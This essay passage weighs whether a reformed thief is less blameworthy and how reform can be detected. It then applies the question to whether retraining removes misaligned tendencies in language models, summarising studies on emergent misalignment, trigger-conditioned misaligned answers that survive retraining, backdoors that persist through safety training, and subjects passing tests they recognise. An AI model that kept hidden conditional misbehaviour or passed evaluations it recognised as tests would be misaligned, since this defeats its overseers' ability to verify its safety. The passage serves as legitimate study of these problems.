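How the character changed matters most when the cause is brain injury. Suppose the accident had left Ivan unable to understand what property is, and he now snatched any shiny thing he saw. Under Hume's theory, this seems to count as greed, and Ivan seems as blameworthy as before. If the accident had made him placid instead, Hume would have to count him as reformed. Neither verdict seems right, because Ivan no longer has a character for which anyone could hold him accountable. Khoury and Matheson would treat him like Brian, whose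 brain damage ended his moral agency, and say he isn't blameworthy for anything. Clarke thinks someone in this condition is still blameworthy for what he did before, and adds that there might even be a point in blaming him, because this could show solidarity with his victims.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that Hume's own writings contain the beginnings of a better account, which closely ties responsibility to the capacity to feel moral sentiments about oneself and others. Someone who never looks at himself as others see him will be shameless and will lack the virtues that depend on moral reflection. Suppose Peter's pill had stopped him stealing by dulling all his feelings, so that he no longer wanted money or anything else very much. He would be harmless, but he would have lost his capacity for shame along with his greed. His character would therefore differ from the one Rose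 acquired, even if neither of them ever stole again.

So how the character changed can matter indirectly, because some ways of changing it damage the capacities that a responsible person needs. But Russell's point doesn't answer the pill objection, because Clarke's man could keep all these capacities. He could describe his new desires accurately, reflect on them and decide to keep them.

### How people judge changed offenders

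Hume claimed that people ordinarily think repentance wipes off every crime. In *Parole and the moral self*, Gomez-Lavin and Prinz (2019) report two experiments on how people judge offenders who have changed. The participants were American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

The 120 participants in the first experiment read about James Wilson, who killed another driver while texting and has served eight years of a ten-year sentence. In one version, his moral values have really changed and crime no longer interests him. In the other, his morals haven't really changed, but crime has little appeal now that he knows its consequences, which makes him rather like the watched thief. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7, with these average results:

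| Question | Values changed | Only behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| Is he the same person as when he entered prison? (7 = exactly the same) | 2.05 | 3.05 |
| Does he deserve release? (7 = definitely) | 5.73 | 4.97 |
| Should he get parole? (1 = definitely grant it) | 2.10 | 3.03 |
| Will he feel an urge to commit a crime? (7 = very unlikely) | 5.80 | 4.67 |

People were more lenient when Wilson's values had changed, but they leaned towards releasing him in both versions. They also thought he was less likely to feel an urge to commit a crime if his values had changed, which would be a reason to release him even if he were just as blameworthy as before. Gomez-Lavin and Prinz tried to rule out this explanation statistically. Judgments about whether Wilson was the same person accounted for about two-thirds of the effect on parole, and expected urges didn't predict parole once the analysis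 took the other answers into account. This is some evidence that people weren't thinking only about the risk. But the participants gave all these ratings after reading the same story, so the analysis can't establish which judgment caused which.

In the second experiment, 181 people read that a parole board had either granted or refused Wilson's request, and rated the decision from 1 (completely defensible) to 7 (not at all defensible). Granting parole was rated 2.19 on average if his values had changed and 2.98 if they hadn't. Refusing it was rated 4.18 if they had changed and 3.34 if they hadn't. Gomez-Lavin and Prinz conclude that people want to exonerate those who change morally. That seems too strong, since an average of 4.18 is close to the middle of the scale, so people were roughly neutral about keeping a morally changed man in prison for the rest of his sentence.

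Gomez-Lavin and Prinz also never asked directly whether Wilson was responsible or to blame. In pilot tests, people still strongly wanted to punish the offender even when they thought the offender had changed a great deal, and even when the crime was cheating on taxes. The researchers treated this as a distortion and asked about parole instead. Clarke could say that the pilot tests came closer to the real question. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have thought Wilson deserved less punishment but was still just as responsible.

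Mott (2018), in *Statutes of limitations and personal identity*, asked about criticism as well as punishment. In his first study, 275 people read about John, who drove home drunk without hitting anything. The police find a video of this the next day or up to thirty years later. The more time had passed, the less people agreed that it was right to arrest and punish him (a standardised coefficient of −0.32, a moderate effect). A second study, with 277 people, found a similar decline when a friend discovered what John had done and criticised him severely (−0.27). In both studies, people also saw John as less connected to his earlier self as time passed, which statistically explained part of the decline.

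It may not have been the main part, at least for punishment. In the first study, the best predictor of people's answers was whether they thought John had a right to stop worrying about being arrested. Someone could think this about a man who hadn't changed at all. (The question is also so close to asking whether the police should arrest him that a strong link isn't surprising.)

Mott's other three studies kept the time fixed and varied whether John had changed. He shoplifts an mp3 player in his first year at college, when he is either a punk with a mohawk or a jock who plays football. By graduation he has either stayed the same or become the other type, and someone discovers the theft four years later. In one study, with 245 participants, people thought criticism less appropriate if he had changed. Another, with 242, found the same for punishment, as did a repeat with 249. In the repeat,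 people tended to see the change from punk to jock as an improvement, but not the change from jock to punk. How connected they thought John was to his earlier self explained their views on punishment, but whether they thought he had become a better person did not.

Nearly every view has trouble explaining this. It supports Khoury and Matheson's general idea that connectedness matters to blame, but not Khoury's claim that only the states behind the act are relevant, since a mohawk has nothing to do with shoplifting. Perhaps people took John's new friends and clothes as a sign of deeper changes. If not, either a person's whole psychology counts, or people let an irrelevant difference affect their judgment.

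None of these experiments compared different routes to the same character. The closest evidence concerns whether people think someone is still the same person. Gomez-Lavin and Prinz describe earlier studies in which moral change affected these judgments more than memory loss did, whether the moral change came from brain injury, drugs or ageing. Moral change also affected them when the person had chosen new values for good reasons. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* discusses Starmans and Bloom's criticism that this kind of research confuses being the same person with being similar. That is less of a problem here, because Khoury and Matheson don't think that being the same person keeps anyone blameworthy. Still, people could judge that Ivan is a different man without judging that he is less to blame.

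In two experiments described in *Consider the tumor* (2023), people punished a criminal less if he had a brain tumour, because they thought he had less free will. They also thought his crime reflected his true self less. This doesn't show how people would judge a man whose brain changed *after* his crime, because a tumour that affected someone when he acted may be an excuse. But people might similarly think that Ivan's honesty isn't really his own, and give him less credit for it than they give Rose.

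A more useful experiment would describe all four thieves, state that they now have the same character, and ask whether it would be a mistake for the owner to go on privately resenting each of them. If people let off only Rose, that would suggest that ordinary blame responds to remorse, as Carlsson thinks, and not to character alone, and it would count against Hume's explanation of how people judge. But it wouldn't show who is blameworthy, because people can be wrong about this, as they probably were if they thought a change of hairstyle made John less to blame. Mott similarly thinks his own results help to explain why statutes of limitations persist but don't show whether they are justified.

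## Telling a changed character from good behaviour

In their parole experiments, Gomez-Lavin and Prinz told people whether James Wilson's values had changed. Nobody can tell a parole board or a shop owner this. On Hume's account, people know one another's motives only through actions, which are signs of them. The evidence that a thief has reformed must therefore come from his conduct since the theft, and a thief who wanted to seem reformed would take care over that conduct. His conduct includes any apology, which he can make without being sorry.

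The thief himself may not know much better than others do whether his character has changed. Hume adds that a man who does grateful things without feeling grateful may be trying to "disguise to himself" his lack of gratitude. Similarly, a thief might take ten years without stealing as proof that he is honest, even though he worked under cameras the whole time.

### The opportunity test

Some conduct is much better evidence of a changed character than other conduct. In *Mishneh Torah, Repentance*, part of his twelfth-century code of Jewish law, Maimonides says that a person has repented completely when he meets the situation in which he sinned, has the power to sin again, and refrains because of his repentance alone and not from fear or lack of strength. In his example, a man who once had a forbidden sexual relationship is later alone with the same woman, in the same country. He still loves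 her and is as physically able as before, but he abstains.

The test comes from the Talmud. In the passage quoted in Sefaria's *How do we make Teshuvah?* (*teshuvah* is the Hebrew word for repentance), Rav Yehuda speaks of the same woman, the same time and the same place. Each condition excludes another explanation of the man's good conduct:

- He is in the same situation. Somewhere else, as the commentary *Teshuvah Chapter 2* points out, factors other than repentance might prevent him from sinning.
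- He is able to do it again, unlike the injured thief.
- He isn't afraid, unlike the watched thief.
- He refrains because he has repented, unlike the waiting thief, who leaves the till alone because he wants the safe.

An onlooker can roughly check the first three conditions, but she has to infer the fourth by ruling out other explanations. If a thief could easily have taken the money and had no other reason to leave it, he probably left it because he has changed. This inference is only as reliable as the onlooker's list of other reasons. The waiting thief is neither weak nor afraid, so an owner who checked only for weakness and fear would wrongly conclude that he had changed.

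It can also be hard to say what counts as fear. The commentary tells the story of Nathan bar Ukvah, who wanted a married woman so badly that he fell ill. When she later needed money and offered herself in return for a loan, he agreed, but then "was suddenly overcome by the fear of God" and sent her home. The commentary calls him a classic example of a penitent, but it also mentions a reading of Maimonides on which fear of divine punishment doesn't count as repentance. If Nathan felt that kind of fear rather than reverence, he was rather like the watched thief, except that he could never expect the watching to stop.

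The man in Maimonides' example still feels the old desire, so the tempted thief is a better model of complete repentance than the reformed thief, who has nothing to resist when he passes an open till. Khoury and Matheson would rank the two men in the opposite order, because the tempted thief has kept more of the motives behind his theft. The opportunity test can't settle this disagreement. An onlooker can't even use it to distinguish the two men, since both leave the money alone.

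Maimonides doesn't make passing the test a condition of forgiveness. A man who repents only in old age, when he can no longer do what he did before, is still a penitent, though not at a high level. God forgives even someone who repents on the day he dies. So the injured thief could repent tomorrow, although he could never prove it at a till. (For theft, Maimonides adds that the thief must repay the victim and appease him, which none of the five has done.)

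A sensible penitent may also avoid situations in which he could prove his repentance. According to *Teshuvah Chapter 2*, a penitent must put a great distance between himself and whatever tempts him to sin. A tempted thief who followed this advice would look for a job that didn't involve handling cash. That choice would be some evidence of his resolve. Working alone with cash every night without stealing would be stronger evidence, but it would also expose him to more temptation.

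### How much a clean record proves

An invented example can show how much opportunity matters. Suppose half of 1,000 former thieves have reformed, and shop owners first watch them all on camera for a year. Of the reformed thieves, 98% have a clean record (tills sometimes come up short for innocent reasons). So do 95% of the unreformed ones, because they know about the cameras.

That gives 490 reformed thieves with clean records and 475 unreformed ones, so 490 of the 965 thieves with clean records, or about 51%, have reformed. A clean year under cameras is weak evidence of reform, because nearly all the thieves would have had one whether or not they had reformed. Even ten such years in a row would raise the figure only to about 58%.

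Suppose instead that the owners had left each thief alone with an open till for one evening, and that each believed nobody would ever find out. This time 95% of the reformed thieves leave the money, but only 40% of the unreformed ones do. That makes 475 reformed and 200 unreformed thieves, so about 70% of those who leave the money (475 out of 675) have reformed. Leaving the money on that one evening is therefore better evidence of reform than ten years of good behaviour on camera.

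After five such evenings, the chance that the thief has reformed rises to about 99%, because about 387 of the reformed thieves would leave the money every time, but only about 5 of the others would. The injured thief's clean record leaves the chance at 50% however long it gets, since he would have that record whether or not he had reformed.

The result also depends on the starting probability. If only one thief in ten had reformed, one unwatched evening without a theft would raise the chance that a given thief had reformed from 10% to about 21%, and five would raise it to about 89%. A theft is stronger evidence than an evening without one. If the chance started at 50% and the thief took the money on the first evening, it would fall to about 8%.

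The figure of 99% depends on the five evenings being *independent*, which means that an unreformed thief who leaves the money once is no likelier than before to leave it the next time. This is a big assumption. Some unreformed thieves may notice that the owner has never before forgotten to lock the till, and work out what she is doing. A thief who recognises one test will probably recognise the others. Suppose that those who recognise the tests leave the money as reliably as reformed thieves do:

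| Unreformed thieves who recognise every test | Chance of reform after five clean tests | Limit, however many clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| One in ten | 90% | 91% |
| Half | 66% | 67% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

If every unreformed thief can recognise the tests, passing them is no evidence of reform. If only half can, the owners learn something from the first few tests, which catch the other half. After that, further tests of the same kind can't help, because the only unreformed thieves left are those who recognise the tests and pass every time.

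The waiting thief doesn't need to recognise a test to pass it. He leaves every small sum alone in case somebody is testing him, and because £2,000 is worth less to him than the keys to the safe. An owner could expose him only by offering him something he wanted more than her continued trust, and she might reasonably prefer not to know. Opportunities that nobody arranged, such as a customer's wallet under a bench, are harder to recognise. But these are rare, and people seldom hear about them unless the thief reports the wallet himself, which the waiting thief would willingly do to gain more trust.

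### Reading remorse

Officials can rarely observe how someone acts when they could offend with little risk of being caught. Prisoners live under constant supervision, so good behaviour in prison is usually weak evidence of a changed character. Courts and parole boards therefore often look for remorse instead, and a defendant who shows it may get a shorter sentence, as under the US federal sentencing guidelines.

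Zhong (2015) interviewed 23 judges from Connecticut's criminal courts for *Judging Remorse*. They disagreed about whether anyone can recognise remorse. One, after forty years of dealing with people, claimed to be "pretty good at picking out the fakers". Another thought it "the height of arrogance" for judges to think they could tell from the bench whether someone was truly sorry.

The judges also read the same behaviour in opposite ways, so they can't all be right. In an Alford plea, a defendant accepts a conviction without admitting that he committed the crime. Some judges saw this as a tactical choice that revealed nothing about remorse, while another called it "the opposite of remorse". Some thought that remorse mattered more in property crimes because the offender could pay the victim back, but others said that paying didn't necessarily show remorse. Zhong recruited the judges partly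 through referrals from other judges, so his interviews show the range of their opinions but not how common each one is.

Even skilled judges may be unable to tell from a defendant's appearance whether he is remorseful. Bronnimann (2020), in *Remorse in Parole Hearings*, cites a 2016 review that found no evidence of any facial expression, body language or other physical marker that identifies remorse. A defendant who looks miserable may be ashamed rather than remorseful. The two feelings are easy to confuse, but in the research Bronnimann describes, people prone to guilt tended to have more empathy, while people prone to shame tended to have less and to blame others.

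A defendant's looks and background can mislead observers too. Zhong describes work by the law professor Martha Duncan on seven children, aged nine to seventeen, who had committed serious crimes. Adults thought a child lacked remorse if the child joked, kept an impassive face or slept peacefully after a killing. Duncan argued that each of these could equally be a way of coping or hiding distress. Bronnimann lists race, culture, gender, class and mental impairment among the factors that can distort judgments of remorse. *New research examines “remorse bias” in legal decision-making* (2026) reports that Berryessa and Greberman interviewed more than 60 state trial judges and developed a model of how such distortions arise. Their findings suggest that misjudged remorse may particularly affect the sentences of defendants who already face criminal stereotypes.

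Judging character by remorse also risks counting the same evidence twice. In the Capital Jury Project, researchers interviewed people who had served on juries in death penalty cases. Zhong reports that these jurors tended to see more remorse in defendants who seemed to love their families, and less in those with a history of violence. If jurors partly infer a defendant's remorse from what they already think of his character, they can't then use that remorse as further evidence that his character is good.

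Sincere and faked remorse may look different. PsyPost's *Behavioral clues show fabricated versus genuine displays of remorse* (2011) reports a study by Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues in which people who faked remorse showed a greater range of emotional expressions than people who felt it. But it would take a further study to show that judges can use such differences in court, where they have only a short time with a defendant who has good reason to prepare.

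A man can be completely sincere at his hearing and steal again a month later, so even a perfect lie detector couldn't fully establish whether his character has changed. Young and Chimowitz (2022) similarly say in *How parole boards judge remorse* that judging remorse takes more than detecting lies or finding out whether an emotion is authentic, because remorse unfolds over time and involves how a person's present motives and beliefs relate to his past ones.

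Young and Chimowitz interviewed California parole commissioners, who decide whether to release people serving life sentences. The commissioners' judgments of remorse depended on how they thought a prisoner related to the law and to "carceral logic", roughly the way of thinking about crime and punishment within the prison system. They used this in place of knowing the prisoner's heart or mind, which Young and Chimowitz call impossible. It seems a poor substitute, because the waiting thief would study how the commissioners think and give them what they wanted, while a man who was deeply sorry but thought prisons were unjust might look unreformed.

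If remorse is a good sign of reform, people who express it should commit fewer crimes afterwards. Many judges and parole officers believe they do, but Bronnimann calls the evidence equivocal. A 1988 study of offenders after probation found no statistically significant link. Zhong mentions other studies that did find one, mainly among young offenders, but says the data are sparse. A weak link would be hard to interpret, because it might mean that remorse does little to stop people reoffending, or only that many people who express remorse don't feel it.

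### Staying out of trouble

Another approach is to ignore what offenders say and count the years since their last arrest. If former offenders who have gone many years without an arrest are no more likely than other people their age to be arrested again, an employer has good reason to hire them despite their old convictions. Their low risk doesn't show that most of them have changed, however, because the risk in a group can fall a long way even if nobody in it changes.

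Suppose that 1,000 people have just left prison. Half have a 40% chance of arrest in any year and half have a 4% chance, and these chances never change. In the first year, the average risk is 22%. After five years, about 39 of the high-risk people and 408 of the low-risk people still have no new arrests, and this group's average risk for the next year is about 7%. For those with no new arrests after ten years, it is about 4%. The average falls because most of the high-risk people have been arrested and are no longer counted, even though nobody has reformed.

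The low-risk people in this example might still have better characters than the others, but if they always did, a clean record wouldn't show that they had changed *since* their crimes, which is what Hume's argument requires. Real offenders may still change, but the example shows that a falling rate of arrest doesn't establish that they do.

There are other reasons why a person might go years without an arrest:

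- He is still committing crimes, but the police haven't caught him.
- He has grown older, has a bad back and finds burglary too much effort.
- He has a job or a family that he is afraid of losing.
- He lives in a village where everybody knows him.

A man who at first obeys the law only to keep his job may reform as he comes to care about the people he works with, but his arrest record looks the same whether or not this has happened. Even if his risk of reoffending fell to the level of the general population, that would be weak evidence that he had become very honest, since plenty of people who have never stolen anything would do so if they were sure of getting away with it.

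It can also be a mistake to infer an unchanged character from bad behaviour. The tempted thief might give in on one bad night in ten years and be arrested. His motives could still be far better than those of the watched thief, whose record is clean.

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether someone's character has changed or only their behaviour. Bronnimann says that the likelihood of reoffending is by far the most pressing concern for a parole board. If a thief will spend the rest of his life under cameras that never break, it is probably safe to release him, even if he still wants to steal.

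### Being less culpable and seeming so

This evidence helps settle whether other people are entitled to believe that a thief is less culpable than he was, which is a separate question from what makes him less culpable. On Khoury and Matheson's view, a thief becomes less blameworthy as he loses the motives behind the theft, even if nobody sees the change. If he later leaves an open till alone, he gives its owner a reason to believe that he has changed, but he doesn't become any less blameworthy by doing so. Had the owner locked the till, the thief would have been just as reformed, but she would have known less about it.

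So people can be reasonable and still wrong about whether an offender has changed. An owner with ten years of good evidence may stop blaming a thief who is only waiting for his chance and is as blameworthy as ever. She may also go on blaming a man who reformed in prison, because he has had no chance to show it. Khoury and Matheson can say that her blame is reasonable but doesn't fit him. But her lack of evidence isn't evidence that he hasn't reformed, and if nobody could have tested him, she can fairly conclude only that she doesn't know whether he has.

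Which evidence matters also depends on what reduces blameworthiness. The opportunity test suits Khoury and Matheson's view fairly well, because it tests motives. It suits Carlsson's less well, because on his view the owner needs to know how much guilt the thief has felt. A man whose greed wore off can pass every test without having felt any guilt. The worker with the violent temper might feel all the guilt he deserves and still fail the test the next time he is angry. Carlsson therefore has more reason than Khoury and Matheson to want a way of recognising remorse, but the evidence that officials can recognise it is poor.

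Clarke can accept all of the evidence as a reason to trust the thief or to stop resenting him, and still deny that any of it bears on culpability.

How sure people need to be that someone has reformed depends on what they are deciding. A 70% chance that a thief has reformed might be enough to give him a job in the stockroom but not the keys to the safe. How much he is to blame for the theft doesn't depend on which job he is being considered for. A bank that refuses to employ him and a charity that takes him on may agree about how blameworthy he is, and even about how likely he is to steal.

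Forgiveness may require less evidence than trust. Maimonides tells a wrongdoer who has paid what he owes to ask his victim for forgiveness. If the victim refuses, the wrongdoer should come back with three friends, up to three times. After that he may leave the matter, and Maimonides considers the victim who still refuses to be the sinner. (If the victim was his teacher, he should ask a thousand times if necessary.) Maimonides says that the victim should forgive "with a complete heart and a willing spirit", and doesn't tell the victim to wait until the wrongdoer has faced the same temptation again and resisted it. Presumably an owner who followed this advice could forgive the thief when he asked her to, and wait a few years before deciding whether to trust him with the keys.

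## Whether retraining changes a model's disposition

A company that finds its language model giving dangerous advice can train it further until the advice improves. Whatever produced the bad advice may then be gone, or it may still be there but no longer show. A shop owner faces much the same uncertainty about a thief who stole from him but has behaved well for the ten years since.

Asking whether retraining changes a model's disposition doesn't assume that models can be blameworthy. A model may have none of the capacities that make a person a fitting target of blame, but it can have a disposition in the sense that a glass can, because it can have a lasting tendency to give certain answers to certain prompts. Only the inference from conduct to its lasting cause carries over from the case of the thieves. The researchers who ran the retraining experiments weren't testing Hume's ideas and didn't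 compare their work to his.

### Weights, retraining and apologies

A language model predicts what comes next in a text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its predictions depend on its *weights*, usually billions of numbers that developers set by training. In *pre-training*, a program runs the model on a huge amount of text and adjusts the weights slightly after each passage, so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually came next.

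*Retraining* continues this process with less data and a narrower aim. In most of the relevant experiments, developers supply prompts with the answers they want, and the program makes those answers more probable. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, and the program makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

Suppose a user complains about some dangerous advice, and the model replies that it is sorry and won't do it again. The apology doesn't change the model's weights. It may well affect the rest of that conversation, because it is now part of the text the model takes in. But unless the company carries text over between conversations or later trains on this one, someone who asks the same question in a new conversation will get an answer from the same weights, without the apology. Unlike a thief's apology, which may express a lasting resolve, the model's apology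 changes nothing in the model that could outlast the conversation.

Retraining changes the weights, so it changes at least some of the model's dispositions. A retrained model differs in this way from the watched thief, since the cameras changed only his circumstances. A separate program that blocks a model's bad answers would be more like the cameras. It remains uncertain after retraining which dispositions have changed. The model may have lost a general tendency to give harmful answers, or it may only have learned new answers to the kinds of prompts the developers used.

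### Narrow faults with broad causes

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks whose answers contained security holes nobody had asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and recommended dangerous medical treatments. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

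The model's other answers suggest that the training had changed something more general than a tendency to write bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results by training GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers about the same subjects had no such effect.

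Wang and colleagues then looked for a common cause inside the models. When a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break these down into about 2.1 million *features*, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen after the bad training, then narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned answers. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models give fewer.

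This resembles Hume's inference from a person's various actions to one lasting principle behind them, but the researchers could also strengthen or weaken the supposed cause and observe the effect. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training, and that training on bad answers then strengthens the villains because they are more likely to give such answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with the features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

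The effects of training can also spread beyond the original setting when the trained behaviour isn't villainous. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained only in the role of an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. The models learned to react as if they held a certain belief, such as that they were worthless. Outside that role, they still chose the belief on a questionnaire more often than chance in all 30 combinations of model and setting. The effect was 44–88% as large as in the original role. On a separate task, most of the models with the "worthless" training were about 12 to 15 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than models with the opposite training.

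"Belief" may be too strong a word for this. But if training can instil a tendency that generalizes well beyond the training examples, retraining presumably can too. That doesn't show what happens to the old tendency.

### Gone, outweighed or conditional

There seem to be three main possibilities after retraining:

- The old tendency is *gone*, as the reformed thief's greed is.
- It is still there but *outweighed*, like the tempted thief's desire for money.
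- It is *conditional*, so it shows itself only in some circumstances, as the watched thief's would if the cameras broke.

To judge whether retraining has removed a bad disposition, we can compare the retrained model with a copy that never had the bad training. If the retrained model is no more inclined to give harmful answers than this copy, then the tendency that the bad training added is gone. GPT-4o had a toxic persona feature before anyone trained it on insecure code, and nearly any model can write lines for a villain. Retraining doesn't need to remove this ability, just as a thief can reform and still know how to steal.

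The three possibilities predict different things:

| | Gone | Outweighed | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| New situations | No more harmful answers than the comparison copy gives | Harmful answers wherever the new tendency is weak | Harmful answers to prompts with certain features, and hardly any to others |
| Later training on unrelated data | No more change for the worse than in the copy | The old behaviour may return as the new tendency weakens | The same prompts may go on producing harmful answers |
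| Internal measurements | Much the same as in the copy | The old cause is still active, or ready to be, with something working against it | The old cause is quiet until the right prompt comes |

The comparison copy matters most for later training, because training on even harmless data can make a model's answers less safe. A retrained model that gets worse has therefore not necessarily returned to its earlier disposition. The possibilities can also overlap, since a tendency that is outweighed on almost all prompts may still determine the answer on a few kinds, and it will then look conditional.

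### How fast conduct improves

Wang and colleagues misaligned a GPT-4o model by training it on 6,000 insecure programming answers, then retrained it on secure ones. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers to 44 test prompts were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Another copy of the misaligned model, retrained on correct health advice, gave misaligned answers 0.5% of the time after the same number of steps.

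Fewer than 150 good examples nearly undid the broad effect of 6,000 bad ones, even when the good examples were about a different subject. But the copy given health training was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy given code training. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from the original subject reverse the bad training more fully, while examples from another subject mainly suppress its spread. In a wider set of tests, every harmful behaviour became rarer, but some hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

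The improvement also occurs in models other than GPT-4o. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) covers three other families, Qwen, Llama and OLMo. For Qwen, the researchers combined 12 kinds of bad training with 12 kinds of retraining. Misalignment was low after most kinds of retraining, whether or not the retraining resembled the original bad data. This is good evidence of how the models behave but not of why, since the reformed thief and the tempted thief would both do well on a test of conduct.

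Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to sharply reduce misaligned answers, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring them back. At first, retraining seemed to have both removed the model's tendency to give such answers and protected it against relearning that tendency.

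The researchers then noticed that the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the retrained model again, and they report that much of the apparently rapid improvement disappeared. The model's conduct had depended partly on this superficial difference. They tested only one model, so this doesn't overturn the other results. But it would be worth checking answer lengths in other experiments before concluding that a few dozen good examples can change a model's general tendencies.

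### Prompts that bring the old behaviour back

Maimonides's test of a penitent was to put him back in the situation in which he had sinned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-4o, after training it on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. They asked it eight general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Sometimes they told it to fill in a template and present its answer as Python code, which made the prompt look more like the insecure-code training.

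After training on 10,000 good examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the template, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. GPT-4o without either kind of training gave none.

The retrained model seems to have kept a slight conditional tendency. Dubiński and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of the eight questions from each of three trained models, or 2,400 in all. If they counted every answer, 0.41% is about ten answers. This model is far less bad than the watched thief. Still, the difference probably wasn't a fluke, since they found similar results with other good data and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

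The effect was much larger when the same round of training mixed good and bad examples. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions but 22.3% of questions with the template. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of questions with the template. This isn't strictly retraining after bad behaviour, but a company might well try to correct a fault by adding good examples to its data without finding all the bad ones. The resulting model could pass ordinary tests and fail on unusual prompts.

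A further experiment by Dubiński and colleagues suggests why this happens. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when they told it that they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when they said that they were on a road trip. Because the safe recipes contained no fish, they gave training no chance to correct the model's behavior on that subject. Similarly, helpful conversation contains few Python templates, so it offers little chance to correct the model's behavior on those. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that good code corrected the effects of training on bad code better than good health advice did.

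Developers can include the circumstances that matter in the retraining only if they know what they are, and these can be hard to guess. In another of these experiments, GPT-4.1 learned answers that matched Hitler's biography, and every training prompt included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models nearly always gave their name as Hitler when given that instruction, but rarely or never did without it. Some also did so when the instruction was *never* to adopt an unexpected character, because the wording was similar enough to bring the behaviour back despite the opposite meaning. Someone testing the model would be unlikely to think of trying that instruction.

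Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that some behaviour that they had trained into models survived later safety training.

### Later training and relearning

Someone who has given up stealing may start again if he goes back to his old friends. For a model, the closest equivalent is further training, which can test whether an old tendency remains even when no prompt brings it out.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return to what they learned in pre-training. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair stretches each spring in inverse proportion to its stiffness. In their theory, the size of a dataset corresponds to stiffness, so if pre-training used 10,000 times as much data as safety training, a little further training would disturb what the model learned in safety training about 10,000 times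 as much as what it learned in pre-training. The theory depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which they say needs more study.

Their experiments fit the general idea. The researchers trained two small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples did better at first, but their safety fell faster under the unsafe training, then levelled off. The same thing happened with positive and negative film reviews, and the initial fall was faster in larger models.

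If a model's safe answers come only from a thin layer of later training, its tendency to give unsafe ones seems outweighed rather than gone. But the same reasoning applies to bad behaviour that a model learns late. GPT-4o had already gone through pre-training and safety training when researchers trained it on insecure code. Its misalignment therefore also came from a thin layer of later training, which may be why so few good examples corrected it.

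In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found that this pull works in both directions. After they trained small models on misaligned answers, misalignment dropped within a few steps of training on good ones. In their theory, a model's current distribution of answers produces a *rebound force* against whichever kind of answer dominates. The force is stronger when those answers are all alike. New training data adds a *driving force* towards the answers it contains.

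They also tested what happens when a model is trained on the old data again. They gave copies of a model different amounts of one kind of training, reversed its effect with the opposite kind, and then repeated the first kind. For the last stage, they used copies whose behaviour was as close as possible to the original model's. The copies that had originally had more of the first kind of training relearned it faster. This happened with safe answers, misaligned answers and film reviews. So something in the weights still depended on the earlier training after the behaviour had gone.

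To see how this could happen, suppose two models each give a harmful answer 1% of the time. In one model, a tenth of the harmful answers are of the kind in the old bad data, and in the other, nine-tenths are. Counting harmful answers would not distinguish the two models. But in the simplest version of the theory, an answer gains probability faster if it is already more probable. Training on the same bad example would therefore initially push the second model towards harmful answers about nine times as fast (0.9 ÷ 0.1).

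Huang and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't audit a model "by behavior alone". That seems right if someone might later train the model on bad data. But fast relearning doesn't show that the model still has the old tendency. A woman who played the piano as a child may relearn it faster than a beginner would learn it, even if she no longer has any tendency to play. Similarly, a reformed thief might return to stealing faster than someone who had never stolen would start, but few people would say this showed he hadn't reformed. Fast relearning shows that the bad training left a trace, which could be either the old tendency, now outweighed by others, or just a readiness to acquire it again.

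Later training on unrelated data is a better test, because it doesn't teach the old behaviour again. Huang and colleagues gave models safety training and then trained them on general instructions unrelated to safety. The models became less safe, and did so faster when their safe answers had all followed a similar template. They had the unsafe tendency before any safety training, so the result fits the prediction for an outweighed tendency quite well. To learn whether the same holds for a model retrained after becoming misaligned, someone would have to give it and a comparison copy the same unrelated training and see whether it got worse faster than the copy.

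### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's weights and activations for signs of a disposition, whereas nobody can look inside a thief and find his greed. In an influential early study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) located sets of weights in GPT2-medium, a small and already old model, that made insulting and obscene words more probable. They then used pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations to train the model to favour the non-toxic ones. Its average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

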